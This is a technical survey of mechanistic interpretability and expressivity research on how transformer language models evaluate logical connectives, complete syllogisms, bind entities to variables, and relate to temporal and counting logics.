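Hong and colleagues think the last layer does something like this matching, but they have not confirmed the exact algorithm. They confirmed that the layer uses information about the connective. When they replaced the second layer's output with its output from a prompt containing the other connective, accuracy fell from 100 to about 71 percent.

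The small models therefore combine steps that the pretrained models perform separately. They start evaluating the facts before matching them to a rule, and they use one layer for several functions. They also rely on every problem having the same two chains. The direction that distinguishes the chains would be useless for a problem with three connectives, so perfect accuracy here does not mean the models have a general method for applying rules.

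### Eleven laws in four models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of formulas. It tests two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, along with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, and asks for the value of "not A or not B". In two-step problems, the model first has to work out an intermediate value. For example, the prompt might define C as "A and B", state that D is true, and ask for the value of "C or D". The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately.

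The problems cover 11 laws of propositional logic, such as De Morgan's law, by which "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B". However, the models only have to evaluate a formula from the values of its letters, and never have to use a law as a rule of inference to turn one formula into another. The study therefore tests whether models can evaluate connectives, which the first letter of a proof tests only indirectly.

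Chen and colleagues found that the models work in stages. Removing the information at the facts did the most damage in early layers, at the formula in middle layers, and at the question in late layers. The order was the same when the prompt gave the formula before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. Within each part of the prompt, information collects at the last token, such as "True" in "A is True".

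In middle layers, the influence of the truth values moves to the letters in the formula, as one would expect if the model has to bind each letter to its value. In late layers, the original truth values still affect the answer, and they affect it more on problems that are harder for the models. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model goes back to the premises when it cannot carry forward everything it needs.

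They sorted the important attention heads into three types by where the heads attend. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between clauses. Transmission heads move information to the end of a clause. Fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, attend from the formula or the question back to the words "True" and "False". They scored every head in the selected pool with three formulas, one for each type, and labeled it by its highest score, so the labels alone do not show that the heads have separate functions.

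Ablation gives better evidence, but only for Qwen3. In Qwen3-14B, when the facts came first, removing the top 16 heads of each type reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.43 for transmission heads, 0.37 for fact-retrieval heads and 0.14 for splitting heads. Removing heads outside the three types did no harm. In Llama, removing eight heads of any one type lowered accuracy to about the same level. In Mistral, removing heads outside the three types also did serious damage. The stages appeared in all four models, but heads may specialize this way only in Qwen3.

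The analysis covers only pairs of prompts, one with the answer "True" and one with the answer "False", in which a model got both right. With the facts first, these made up about 75 percent of the pairs for the Qwen3 models, 38 percent for Llama and 35 percent for Mistral. Random guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time, so the results for Llama and Mistral may include many lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to successful reasoning and do not explain the failures.

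When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B solved every problem based on De Morgan's law but only 54 percent of those based on contradictions such as "A and not A". A contradiction is false whatever value A has, so a solver that recognized the form could ignore the facts. Most of the contradiction problems had two steps, which may explain some of the difficulty, but the model did not reliably apply the general principle.

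The study leaves open what the feed-forward layers compute. Ablation shows which of them matter, but not whether they store the truth values, compute "and" and "or", or combine the results. Since neurons can act as logic gates, these layers are a natural place to look for the connectives. So far, the heads that fetch the values are much better understood than whatever combines them.

### Heads that steer a written proof

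When a model writes out its reasoning, it divides a deduction into separate choices, and researchers can study the attention heads involved in each one. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, had five models work forward from given facts. At each step, a model lists the known facts, selects one or more as premises, names a rule and writes the new conclusion.

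The models were least confident when selecting a premise, deciding whether to stop or add another, and naming the rule. They were usually confident about the conclusion. Once the premises and the rule are written out, modus ponens requires only copying the second half of the rule, and the researchers left that step out of their search for circuits.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for each choice by changing the facts or rules in the prompt so that a different choice became correct, then patching single heads. For each choice, about 3 percent of the heads accounted for most of the effect. Patching those heads together restored nearly all of the logit difference for selecting premises and rules, and 60 to 85 percent for deciding whether to stop. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head accounted for about 30 percent of the effect on the choice of rule.

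Of the three choices, deciding whether to stop is the closest to evaluating "and". If a rule needs both F and K, a model that has selected F must detect that the rule still needs K. To study this, the researchers changed one rule so that the selected premise no longer satisfied it, and gave another rule two conditions, one of which was that premise. The heads that respond to this change match the conditions of rules against known facts. They are mainly in the middle layers, before most of the heads that select the rule. This order is the reverse of the model's written output, where the premises come first, and suggests that the model checks which rules could apply before selecting a premise.

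Heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers. Removing only a few of them does less damage because others carry the same information. The patterns were similar when the models wrote their reasoning in ordinary sentences instead of symbols.

Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the main heads for all three choices, about 3 percent of all heads, and the models could then hardly complete a correct step. Removing the same number of random heads did much less harm. Without the main heads, Microsoft's Phi-4 still wrote proofs in the right format, but its accuracy fell to 35 percent on one existing set of logic problems and 41 percent on another. Scores on a general knowledge test fell less, but not negligibly.

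This experiment does not separate deduction from reading, because some of the removed heads read facts and rules. In one example, the damaged model could no longer use the information in the problem. Setting outputs to zero can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the task. The patching results for individual choices are better evidence of specific functions, but Nguyen and colleagues looked only at attention heads, so these results also leave the role of the feed-forward layers unknown.

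### Retrieving a premise or evaluating a connective

A mechanism can perform modus ponens on a one-condition rule by retrieval alone, finding a rule whose condition matches a known fact and copying the conclusion. The two-layer model that chains implications does this with arbitrary letters. If a rule has several conditions, the mechanism must also check that all of them are met.

A single attention head could do both. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) treats one step of deduction as a function from the set of known propositions to a larger set, which adds the conclusions of all the rules that apply, and constructs a small transformer that computes it. To see how attention can do this, let s be a list with a 1 for each known proposition and a 0 for each of the others, and let c mark the conditions of a rule in the same way. Then

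```
score = c · (s − 1) = −(number of conditions not yet known)
```

Suppose A and D are known, and the rules are "A and B implies C" and "D implies E". The first rule scores −1 because B is missing, and the second scores 0. If the head multiplies the scores by 10 before converting them to attention weights, the second rule gets over 99.99 percent of the attention, and the head copies E. When several rules apply, the head averages their conclusions, and a feed-forward layer can then set every conclusion that received substantial weight to 1. A blank rule with no conditions gives the head something to attend to when no other rule applies. Handling "or" requires no additional mechanism, since "A or B implies C" is equivalent to the two rules "A implies C" and "B implies C".

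In this construction, the head evaluates the conjunction while finding the rule. Attention to the right rule could therefore reflect either retrieval alone or rule application. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make one condition false and check whether the head still selects the rule. The rule-locating heads in Gemma-2-9B would probably fail this test, because they search for a rule by its conclusion before the fact-processing heads have evaluated its conditions. The condition-matching heads in written proofs come closer to passing, since they respond when a rule gains a condition or stops matching the known facts.

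Most of the mechanism that researchers have traced so far in pretrained models is retrieval: finding the rule, finding the fact and copying the right letter. The models must also evaluate connectives, or they could not do as well as Qwen3 does on De Morgan's law. But apart from the two heads in Gemma-2-27B and the condition-matching heads, researchers have not identified the parts responsible. None of these studies found an internal state in a pretrained model that represents "A or B is true" separately from the values of A and B. If one exists, patching it from a prompt where the disjunction is true into one where both A and B are false should make the model conclude C.

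## Syllogisms, variables and reasoning by form alone

"All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C" is a valid argument, but propositional logic cannot show why. It treats each statement as a single letter, which turns the argument into "P; Q; so R", and that form is invalid. The validity depends on the terms inside the statements. Predicate logic makes them visible with a variable:

```
    ∀x ( A(x) → B(x) )
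    ∀x ( B(x) → C(x) )
so  ∀x ( A(x) → C(x) )
```

To prove this, we can take any x that is an A. By the first premise x is a B, and by the second it is a C. The proof uses no other fact about x, so it holds for every x, and it works for any predicates in place of A, B and C.

A model can often reach the same conclusion by association. If it has read many times that men are mortal, it can complete "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are" without using the premises. Association doesn't help with "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are", which has the same form. A rule of inference would work equally well for both.

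### Suppressing the middle term

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced how GPT-2 medium completes syllogisms. Their main prompts used random capital letters, as in "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B, the middle term that links the premises. The model was correct 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

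The researchers patched activations between prompts that differed in one of two ways. Middle-term corruption replaces the second B with a new letter, giving "All A are B. All D are C." The premises no longer connect, so the best completion is now B, which repeats the first premise. The researchers used this comparison to find components that depend on the shared term. They used all-term corruption, which replaces every letter, to find the heads that carry particular letters to the end of the prompt.

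The resulting circuit has four parts:

1. The ending "all A are" matches the start of "All A are B". Some heads continue the repetition and promote B, the wrong answer.
2. At the second B, induction heads detect that B has occurred before.
3. At C, one head in layer 11 reads from the second B and writes a signal against B.
4. Later heads carry information from the premises to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

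The weights of the head in layer 11 support this account. Kim and colleagues passed all 26 letters through the head's value and output matrices, and each letter strongly lowered its own logit. The name circuit in GPT-2 small also detects a repeated word and then makes the model less likely to predict it.

To test the circuit, the researchers ablated attention heads by replacing their outputs with their average outputs. Ablating the circuit's heads steadily reduced the logit difference between C and B, and keeping only those heads restored the full model's performance. Both results also held with numbers instead of letters, and with "Each A is B" instead of "All A are B". The researchers ablated only attention heads, so the feed-forward layers may also contribute.

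### Other forms and other models

Kim and colleagues then tried all 15 syllogism forms that are valid whatever the terms stand for. These five show the range:

| Premises | Conclusion | Accuracy | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some B are A; all B are C | Some A are C | 84% | necessary and sufficient |
| All A are B; all B are C | All A are C | 67% | necessary and sufficient |
| All A are B; no B are C | No A are C | 59% | necessary only |
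| Some A are B; all B are C | Some A are C | 43% | necessary and sufficient |
| No A are B; all C are B | No A are C | 4% | neither |

The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored at least 60 percent. On eight of the 15 forms, the model preferred B more often than C.

The first and fourth rows differ only in one premise, which is "Some B are A" in the first and "Some A are B" in the fourth. The two premises are logically equivalent, yet accuracy is 84 percent in one row and 43 percent in the other. Repetition probably explains the gap. In the fourth row, the ending "some A are" matches the first premise and so favours B, while in the first row it matches nothing. A mechanism that worked from the logical form of "some" would do equally well on both.

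Llama-3.2-1B and two of the larger Pythia models suppress the middle term in a similar way. Two Qwen2.5 models also suppress it, but at the last position of the prompt instead of at C. This mechanism does not guarantee the right answer. Pythia-410M got 99 percent of the letter problems right, while Pythia-1B, with a comparable pattern of activity, got 30 percent.

### Deriving C or eliminating B

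The small transformer that chains written implications uses B to get to C, as a derivation does, but in GPT-2 medium B is a wrong answer that the circuit has to suppress. Another head in the circuit attends to both A and the second B and appears to suppress both, which leaves C as the only other letter in the prompt. Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as error correction and distinguish it from the systematic use of inference rules.

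Corrupting the middle term cannot show whether a model derives the conclusion or picks the remaining letter by elimination, because replacing the second B both breaks the inference and removes the repetition. Invalid arguments would be a better test. "All A are B" and "All C are B" do not settle whether all A are C, but a model that picks the remaining letter would still complete "Therefore, all A are" with C. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms and compared only B with C as completions, so their experiment could not show whether the model would reject an invalid argument.

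### How plausible content affects the answer

When Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words, the circuit remained necessary. It was also sufficient when the premises were true, as in the argument about men and mortality. When a premise was false, as in the argument about blond people, keeping only the circuit's heads no longer restored the model's performance, so other heads must contribute to these answers.

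A further test changed only the subject, such as "pilots", which should not affect the choice between "people" and "blond". With letters, the change made no difference on average. With words, it reduced the logit difference by 0.66 on average, though the effect varied widely between prompts (standard deviation 1.27). Kim and colleagues attribute this effect to attention heads that bring in knowledge from training, but the test does not identify those heads. A search for the heads that move terms to the end of the prompt also gave noisier results with words than with letters.

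Accuracy also depends on content in other models:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Plausibility cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-410M did worse with true premises than with false ones. Content effects also don't prove that a reasoner has no rules. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that people's world knowledge also interferes with their judgments of validity.

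### Binding one thing to another

A variable is useful only if something records which value it currently has. If a prompt places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries, a model has to keep the two pairs apart to answer "Bangkok" when asked about Bob. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that LLaMA-30B marks both members of a pair with what they call a binding ID:

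```
Alice:  f(Alice) + b₁        France:    g(France) + c₁
Bob:    f(Bob) + b₂          Thailand:  g(Thailand) + c₂
```

Here f and g represent the person and the country, and the b and c vectors are the IDs. When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID corresponds to Bob's.

If this is right, patching in the activations of a different country from the same position in another prompt should make the model pair Alice with that country, and it did. The order of the activations should also not matter once they carry IDs. When the researchers altered the position information so that Alice and Bob gradually changed places, the model still paired each with the right country.

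They also edited the IDs directly. They estimated b₂ − b₁ by averaging over many prompts. Adding this difference to Alice and subtracting it from Bob swapped their IDs without changing their names. Accuracy then fell from at least 99 percent to at most 1 percent, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the countries' IDs as well restored the original pairs and brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

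The IDs depend little on what they bind. With three people and three countries, erasing the IDs reduced accuracy to about chance, 33 percent. Adding IDs estimated from prompts about coloured shapes raised it to 71 percent, compared with 88 percent for IDs from the original task. Blends of two IDs often work as new IDs, and the model confuses entities whose IDs are close together, so the IDs are not discrete labels. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

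In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt used binding to read whole statements out of a model's activations. Their propositional probes turn the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" into WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Simple classifiers first identify the names and jobs at individual tokens. The method then pairs tokens whose activations are similar in the part that carries binding information. The researchers trained the probes on plain English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In tests where a malicious instruction or a gender stereotype led the model to answer wrongly, the extracted statements still matched the text.

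These statements have the form of simple sentences in predicate logic, but the researchers' method assembles them from separate tokens. The results show that the model holds the information needed for each statement, but not whether it uses such statements as premises.

### Position, content and pointers

Later research suggests that binding IDs reflect the order of the pairs. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), the first group gets the first ID, the second group gets the second, and so on. This is consistent with the experiment in which Alice and Bob changed places, because the model had already assigned their IDs before the change.

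Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is not enough in longer lists. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights and up to 20 groups per prompt. In a short example of their method, two prompts each list what four people love and then ask about one of them:

```
                   pairs, in order                            question about
original prompt:   Ann–ale   Joe–jam   Pete–pie   Tim–tea     Tim
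second prompt:     Joe–ale   Ann–pie   Pete–jam   Tim–tea     Ann
```

The researchers replaced the activation at the last position of the original prompt with the one from the second prompt. The model's new answer shows what the activation carried:

| Information in the activation | New answer |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| Content: the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Pointer: the token "pie" | pie |

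The models used all three. They need the pointer for questions such as "Who loves tea?" The activation at "Tim" cannot contain information about the later word "tea", so the model has to find Tim in an earlier step and keep a pointer to that token.

The answer "pie" could also mean that the activation already held the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the second prompt's answer "cod", a word that did not appear in the original prompt. Patching the activation before retrieval did not produce "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to in the original prompt, but patching one layer later did produce it.

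Position worked well for pairs at the start and end of the list. In the middle of a list of 20, it determined the answer in only about 20 percent of cases, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring pairs. The other two signals are sharper and partly make up for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that adds the three signals, with a bell curve for position and a single spike for each of the others. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its predictions for Gemma-2-2b scored 0.95. Predictions from exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every pair as equally likely.

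Filler text made retrieval harder. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first pair, and the content signal also weakened. In predicate logic, by contrast, Loves(Tim, tea) is equally available as a premise no matter how many other facts there are.

Two papers from 2026 extend the study of binding to situations that change or involve several characters. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* describes how Llama-3-70B tracks the beliefs of characters in a story. The model binds a character, an object and the object's state together, and when asked, it follows a pointer back to the state. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* studies how bindings change when two boxes swap their contents. It covers only a single swap, so it does not show whether the mechanism handles a longer series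 of changes.

### Completing a pattern over variables

Binding stores a value, but applying a rule also requires an operation that works on any stored value. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this using patterns of random tokens that have no meaningful association with each other. The prompt gives two examples of the pattern ABA, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", then starts a third, "ks ixe". The next token should be "ks". If the examples had followed ABB, it would be "ixe". Llama-3.1-70B got 95 percent of such problems right.

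Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do this in sequence:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third token of each example to the earlier token that matches it. They record where in the example that token stood, and this place serves as the variable.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads read these records at the end of the prompt and predict which variable comes next.
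- In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this variable in the unfinished example, and copy it.

To tell variables apart from tokens, the researchers used pairs of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons:

```
                  example            unfinished     answer
prompt 1 (ABA):   iac ilege iac      ks ixe         ks
prompt 2 (ABB):   ilege iac iac      ixe ks         ks
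```

If an activation represents the token "ks", patching it from prompt 2 into prompt 1 should change nothing. If it represents the variable, here "repeat the second token", the answer to prompt 1 should become "ixe". Patching had the effect expected of a variable in early layers at the end of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. In a second set of prompts, which kept the same pattern but swapped the last two tokens, patching later layers at the end of the prompt changed the answer, as expected of heads that retrieve tokens.

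Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to ablate almost every head in the model to get the same result.

The variables are not completely separate from the tokens, because the outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contain some information about which tokens the prompt used. But a classifier trained on these outputs to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was over 98 percent accurate on entirely different tokens, so part of each output represents the pattern independently of the tokens.

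Yang and colleagues tested 13 models and found all three kinds of head in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no clear symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared when models solved analogies between letter strings and analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. But the heads used for the word analogies often differed from those used in the other tasks, which suggests a shared strategy rather than a single general mechanism.

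*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model trained on such patterns can learn to complete them, so scale is not strictly necessary. In pretrained models, the examples in the prompt seem to activate a circuit that formed during training. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, patched activations between prompts with different numbers of examples, which raised accuracy from 1 to 56 percent on prompts with no examples and from 17 to 88 percent on prompts with one.

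In logical terms, ABA is the rule that for all x and y, the sequence x, y continues with x. The circuit applies this rule to arbitrary tokens, so it comes much closer to using a variable than the syllogism circuit does. But choosing between ABA and ABB only requires copying a token from one of two positions. The task does not show whether a model could apply a rule with more variables, or use one rule's conclusion as a premise for another.

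### Independent of the tokens, but not of the format

Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads that complete these patterns, called symbolic induction heads, are essentially the same as function-vector heads, which produce compact representations of a task from examples. Most symbolic induction heads are not ordinary induction heads. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, symbolic induction scores correlate at 0.86 with scores for producing function vectors, but at only 0.11 with ordinary induction scores.

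Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a limit to how abstract function vectors are. They extracted the vectors for seven relations, such as "is the opposite of", from prompts in different formats. For the same relation, the vector from an open-ended prompt was nearly perpendicular to the vector from a multiple-choice prompt.

They then added these vectors to Llama-3.1-70B as it processed a prompt ending in "salty", to push the model towards the word's opposite. A vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts mainly promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket.

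Other heads represent relations in much the same way across formats. Vectors that Opiełka and colleagues built from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format the vectors came from. These heads are almost entirely different from the function-vector heads that drive the model's answers. The top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models tested.

Opiełka and colleagues did not test ABA patterns, so their result applies to symbolic induction heads only through the correlation. It does suggest a test in which researchers would patch the variable from a prompt that shows ABA as a list into one that describes the same pattern in a sentence. If the variable is a logical one, it should work in both prompts.

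### Do networks have to implement symbols?

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, so that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system guarantees this because either noun can fill either role, but a neural network could learn one sentence without the other. They added that if a network achieved systematicity by implementing a symbol system, the symbols would still explain thought, and the network would only be the hardware.

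Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without storing symbols as separate parts. In his scheme, each word is multiplied by its role, and the results are added into one vector:

```
"dogs chase cats":   dogs ⊗ chaser  +  cats ⊗ chased
"cats chase dogs":   cats ⊗ chaser  +  dogs ⊗ chased
```

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Adding the word and role vectors without first multiplying each word by its role would give the same total for both sentences. Smolensky holds that rules over symbols describe such a network only approximately, while laws about the vectors describe it exactly.

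Binding IDs can rely on addition because a transformer has a separate vector for each token, so Alice's ID does not get mixed up with Bob's. Within a single vector, *Slot Machines* (2026) finds something closer to Smolensky's scheme. One token's vector can carry traits of both the current and previous entities, and the directions for a given trait in the two roles are nearly perpendicular. The models tested make only limited use of the information about the previous entity.

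Yang and colleagues see support for both sides in their results. Networks can learn to process symbols without built-in machinery for it, but they may have to learn this to reason abstractly. The researchers leave open whether the models implement symbolic operations exactly or approximate them. Griffiths and colleagues favour approximation, for people as well as networks. In their view, logic and grammar describe the problems a mind has to solve, and a network solves them approximately.

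The blurring of position in long lists fits that view, because a symbol system would retrieve the tenth pair as reliably as the first. But it does not settle the question, because people also lose track of sentences with many nested clauses, and some researchers attribute this to limited memory rather than missing rules.

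## Theorems that translate transformers into logical formulas

Researchers still disagree about whether trained networks implement symbolic rules or only approximate them. Theorists have exact answers to the narrower question of which logical formulas a transformer with suitable weights can evaluate on strings of every length. The answers depend on how attention works and how precisely the model stores numbers. In these theorems, a transformer reads a string and accepts or rejects it, usually based on its output at the last position.

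### Formulas that define sets of strings

A formula defines the set of strings that make it true. For example, this first-order formula defines the strings in which every a comes before every b:

```
∀x ∀y ( a(x) ∧ b(y) → x < y )
```

It is true of "aaabb" and false of "aba". A formula that counts can compare how often two symbols occur:

```
#a = #b
```

This is true of "abba" and false of "aaabb". First-order logic with only symbols and their order cannot compare counts without an addition such as # or the majority quantifier M. The formula "Mx b(x)" means that at least half of the positions hold a b.

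Several of the theorems use temporal logic, which has no variables. Each formula is true or false at a given position in a string and describes other positions relative to it. "Earlier a" is true where an a occurs at some previous position. "b since a" is true where an a occurs earlier and every symbol between it and the current position is a b. Linear temporal logic also has "until", which does the same for later positions. Linear temporal logic defines the same sets of strings as first-order logic with order.

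### How attention resembles a quantifier

Suppose the activations contain a 1 at every position with some property and a 0 everywhere else. Under hard attention, a simplification theorists often use, a head attends only to the position with the highest score. If positions with the property score highest, the head copies a 1 when at least one such position exists and a 0 otherwise, so it computes "∃".

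A head that attends equally to all positions instead computes the proportion of positions with the property. Comparing this proportion with one half gives the majority quantifier. Comparing the proportions for two properties is equivalent to comparing their counts, because both proportions have the same denominator, the number of positions.

Practical models use softmax, the formula that turns scores into weights above zero. Softmax can spread attention evenly over n tokens by giving each a weight of 1/n, but with a fixed number of bits, that weight rounds to zero once n is large enough. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) puts this limit at roughly 10⁸ tokens for standard 16-bit numbers and 10⁴² for another common 16-bit format. Few texts approach even the lower limit, but it matters for theorems about strings of every length. Theorists therefore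 distinguish fixed precision from log precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact equivalences

An upper bound is a theorem that every transformer of some kind has an equivalent formula in a given logic. If that logic cannot express a task, no such transformer can do it. A lower bound is the converse theorem, that every formula of the logic has an equivalent transformer of that kind, and an exact equivalence requires both bounds.

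*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that hard-attention transformers are exactly equivalent to linear temporal logic. The transformers in this proof have heads that attend only to earlier positions, and they have no position encodings, the vectors that practical models use to mark each token's position. Such a transformer can recognize repetitions of "ab", but it cannot tell whether a string of only a's has even length.

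A head that breaks ties by choosing the earliest of several equally good positions, instead of the latest, cannot pick out the symbol just before the current one. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) translates transformers with such heads into a weaker temporal logic, whose only temporal operator is "earlier".

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved that fixed-precision softmax transformers are exactly as powerful as this weaker logic if they attend only to earlier positions and have no position encodings. The hard part was reliably detecting whether a symbol appeared earlier, because attention weights can round to zero. Suppose a head can spread its attention over at most 1,000 positions. It then detects an earlier *a* only if there are no more than 1,000 of them. In the next layer, a second head looks for earlier *a*'s at which the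 first head detected an earlier *a*. There are never more than 1,000 of these, so the second head succeeds when the first one fails. Joining the two results with "or" gives the right answer for strings of any length.

Other theorems use logics that can count. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, studied transformers that attend in both directions. Their logic can count positions and compare the counts, for example to define strings with twice as many 1s as 0s. It can also test a position's remainder after division by a fixed number, but not whether one position comes before another. They showed that every such transformer with fixed precision can be translated into a formula of this logic, and that every formula can be translated into such a transformer with unlimited precision.

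Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, make the logic sensitive to order again by counting only up to the current position. They present a temporal counting logic and an equivalent programming language, C-RASP. Every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer that works on inputs of any length, and every fixed-precision transformer of this kind translates back into C-RASP.

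Merrill and Sabharwal proved that any log-precision transformer can be translated into a formula of first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which makes this logic an upper bound on what these transformers can compute. They believe that many of its formulas have no equivalent transformer, so the bound is probably loose. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), they proved that the bound becomes exact if the model gets extra blank tokens after its input. For a string of 100 tokens, a formula with two variables has 10,000 possible assignments of positions to variables, but the model has only 100 positions. With 10,000 blank tokens, each can store the formula's value for one assignment, and attention over these tokens can then evaluate the quantifiers.

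| Transformer | Logic | Result | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention to earlier positions, no position encodings | Linear temporal logic | Exact | Yang and colleagues |
| Softmax over earlier positions, fixed precision, no position encodings | Temporal logic with only "earlier" | Exact | Li and Cotterell |
| Softmax in both directions, fixed precision | Counting without order | Upper bound | Chiang and colleagues |
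| Softmax in both directions, unlimited precision | Counting without order | Lower bound | Chiang and colleagues |
| Softmax up to the current position, fixed precision | C-RASP | Upper bound | Yang and Chiang |
| Softmax up to the current position, unlimited precision | C-RASP | Lower bound | Yang and Chiang |
| Log precision | First-order logic with majority | Upper bound | Merrill and Sabharwal |
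| Equal attention to all top-scoring positions, with blank tokens | First-order logic with majority | Exact | Merrill and Sabharwal |

None of these results exactly describes softmax transformers as people use them, with position encodings and enough precision for any realistic text. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, list the exact power of these transformers as an open problem.

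### Balanced brackets by counting

A string of round brackets is balanced if it has as many closing as opening brackets and no beginning of the string has more closing ones. This translates directly into C-RASP:

```
open(i)   =  number of "(" up to position i
close(i)  =  number of ")" up to position i
bad(i)    =  close(i) > open(i)
accept if, at the last position,  open = close  and the number of bad positions is 0
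```

On the string "())(", the program computes:

```
            (    )    )    (
open        1    1    1    2
close       0    1    2    2
bad         no   no   yes  no
```

The totals are equal, but the third position is bad, so the program rejects the string.

Yang and Chiang's transformer computes both counts in one attention layer. Attention averages over positions, and the input begins with a start token, so the model stores the counts at position 3 as 1/4 and 2/4. The feed-forward layer compares them and records whether the position is bad. A later attention layer averages these results, which gives 1/5 at the last position, and the transformer rejects the input if this value is above zero. Each step of the program has its own pair of dimensions in the residual stream, one for the value and one for its negative.

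Counting is no longer enough to check that brackets are balanced when there are two kinds. In "([)]", each kind balances on its own, but the pairs cross. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) lists this task among those that C-RASP cannot express if brackets can nest to any depth. First-order logic with majority can express it.

### Parity

The parity task is to decide whether a string contains an even number of a's. Several of the counting logics cannot express it, even though it looks like another counting problem.

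A formula in the logic of Chiang and colleagues cannot express parity because it makes only a fixed number of comparisons between counts. Suppose we change the b's in a long string to a's one at a time, using only positions that the formula cannot tell apart. As the number of a's grows, each comparison can switch between true and false at most twice, so the formula's truth value can change only a limited number of times, while parity changes at every step.

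C-RASP and linear temporal logic cannot express parity either. First-order logic with majority can, because it has access to the binary digits of numbers. It can count the a's and check whether the last digit of the total is 0.

What this means for transformers depends on whether the theorem gives an upper or a lower bound. Linear temporal logic is an upper bound for hard attention without position encodings, so no transformer of that kind can compute parity. C-RASP is only a lower bound for softmax attention with unlimited precision, so it doesn't rule out transformers that can do more. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes softmax constructions that compute parity using position encodings whose values grow quickly enough along the text.

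### What written steps add

Parity is easy for a model that can write down intermediate results. For "abaa", it can write "odd, odd, even, odd", where each result depends only on the previous result and the next symbol. Without writing these down, a transformer has to finish in a fixed number of layers, however long the string is.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how much the number of written steps matters, using two standard classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with fixed depth and a reasonable number of gates. This class corresponds to first-order logic with majority. PTIME contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

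| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a log-precision transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or in proportion to log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The PTIME result assumes attention that averages over the top-scoring positions, while the result for unlimited steps also holds for softmax.

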